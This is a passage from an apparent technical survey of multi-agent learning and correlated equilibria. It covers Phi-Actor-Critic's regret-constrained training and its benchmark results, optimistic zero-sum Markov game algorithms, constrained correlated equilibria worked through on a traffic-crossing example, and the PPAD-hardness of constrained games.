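Low regret does not determine which equilibrium the players reach. Lee and colleagues call this the selection gap, and try to close it with a method called Φ-Actor-Critic. It trains neural-network policies to maximise the sum of the players' Q-values, while trying to keep each player's estimated regret $M_i$ below a tolerance $\delta$. Each limit has a penalty weight, which the method updates by

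$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \max\{0,\ \alpha_i + \eta\,(M_i - \delta)\} .$$

The penalty's weight grows as long as the player's regret is too high. Methods that alternate between improving the solution and adjusting these weights are called primal-dual because the weights act as dual variables.

The first tests used three two-player games, each repeated for 25 steps. In a stag hunt, where cooperation gives the highest reward but only if both players choose it, the trained players cooperated. In a version of the crossing, they reached a balanced outcome. They also cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, but this is not a successful choice among equilibria, because mutual cooperation is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, and when the repeated game has a known last step, each player gains by defecting there.

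The larger tests, with five runs for each method, gave mixed results.

- **Covering landmarks together:** Φ-Actor-Critic had the best average reward, −42 compared with −54 for the next best method. But its cumulative regret was 460, while a method with a much lower reward had 44.
- **A chasing game:** The difference between the players' regrets was 54, compared with over 2,000 for the two alternatives. But the average reward was 12.6, while MAPPO, a standard method that trains each player to increase reward, reached 227.7.
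- **Harvest, where overpicking slows the regrowth of apples:** The players collected 134 in total, compared with 117 for MAPPO. MAPPO shared the rewards more equally, and on an index that combines the total with equality, the scores were $99.4 \pm 2.7$ and $95.5 \pm 7.6$.

These tests provide little evidence that the regret limits themselves steer the players. When Lee and colleagues removed the regret penalty in the chasing game, the average reward fell from 12.6 to 10.9, well within the variation between runs, and cumulative regret rose only from 482 to 510. In Harvest, they used the method's own trained estimator to measure possible gains from deviating, so errors in the estimator could hide profitable deviations. Each trained player also chooses its actions separately, based on what it observes, so without a shared signal the players could not reproduce the traffic light at a single meeting.

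### Solving for an equilibrium inside a learning algorithm

A learning algorithm can also use an explicit equilibrium solver. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium*, study zero-sum games with too many states to list in a table. They assume that rewards and transitions are linear in $d$ known features of the state and joint action, so the algorithm only has to estimate weights for the features.

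To encourage exploration, the algorithm gives each player an optimistic estimate of every Q-value. If the data suggest that a joint action is worth between 3 and 5 to the first player, the first player's table contains 5. The second player's table contains 3, because the second player wants the value to be low. The two tables no longer describe a zero-sum game, so finding a Nash equilibrium of the new game could be hard.

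The algorithm instead finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, which takes polynomial time. This is enough because the equilibrium constraints make the first player's optimistic value at least what any fixed action would earn against the second player's action frequencies. The first player's value therefore remains an upper bound, and the second player's remains a lower bound.

Small changes in the tables can make the selected equilibrium jump, as in the earlier examples of selection rules. The usual method of proof fails when this happens, so Xie and colleagues' algorithm rounds its estimates to a grid before solving, which leaves only finitely many possible games. Regardless of the number of states, total regret over $T$ time steps is then at most about $\sqrt{d^3H^3T}$, where $d$ is the number of features and $H$ is the number of steps per episode. With ten features and ten steps, this bound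 averages 1 per episode after ten million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### When the players must also satisfy constraints

Some games limit the players' joint behaviour, for example by capping emissions. Ni and colleagues define a constrained correlated equilibrium as a policy that satisfies all the constraints and from which no player can profitably deviate without breaking their own constraints.

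Suppose a rule at the crossing requires both drivers to yield together at least 60% of the time. No ordinary correlated equilibrium satisfies it, because the most they can yield together in one is 50%. Now suppose a mediator tells both to yield with probability 0.6, and tells each driver to go while the other yields with probability 0.2. A driver told to yield would gain 0.2 on average by always going instead, but that would break the rule. A driver who switched only sometimes, and kept to the rule by also yielding after some "go" instructions, would lose more than the switch gains. The distribution is therefore a constrained correlated equilibrium, and each driver averages 5.4, more than the 5.25 possible without the rule.

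A primal-dual loop can find this equilibrium by adding a bonus $\lambda$ to each driver's payoff whenever both yield. With the bonus, both drivers yield with probability $1/(2-\lambda)$ in the utilitarian program's solution. The loop starts at $\lambda = 0$, raises $\lambda$ while this probability is below 0.6, and settles at $\lambda = 1/3$. Any deviation that respects the rule receives at least as much bonus as obeying, so if it is unprofitable with the bonus, it is also unprofitable without it. The loop works here because the program's solution changes smoothly with $\lambda$. If the solution jumped, the loop could keep overshooting the required frequency.

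With constraints, checking deterministic switches is no longer enough. If the rule required only 50%, always disobeying "yield" would still break it, but a driver could disobey one time in six, bringing the frequency down to exactly 50% and gaining 0.033. Ni and colleagues prove that for Markov policies in finite-horizon games, checking randomised deviations that depend on the current state, time step and recommendation is enough.

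Such an equilibrium does not always exist. When players have separate constraints, the usual existence proof assumes that each player can strictly satisfy their own constraints whatever policy the others follow. For vehicles, this would mean each could always avoid a collision without help from the others. Ni and colleagues give a two-player example in which this condition fails and no equilibrium exists. If all players share the same constraints, a much weaker condition is enough. *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints* (2025) considers only shared constraints, because a constrained Nash equilibrium may not exist without further assumptions.

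As mentioned earlier, finding an equilibrium can be PPAD-hard even when one is certain to exist. Bernasconi and colleagues explain the idea with a two-player zero-sum game in which the first player must choose each action as often as the second does. Let $h$ be their shared action frequencies, let $B$ be the second player's payoff table, and let $v$ be the second player's average payoff. The first player can commit only to $h$, so the coarse constraint gives $-v \ge -h^\top B h$. The second player can commit to any mixed strategy $y$, so $v \ge h^\top B y$. Adding the two gives

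$$h^\top B h \;\ge\; h^\top B y \quad \text{for every } y .$$

The correlation between the players no longer appears, and $h$ must be a best reply to itself. For suitable tables $B$, finding such an $h$ is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Primal-dual loops therefore cannot solve all constrained games in polynomial time unless every problem in PPAD has a polynomial-time algorithm.
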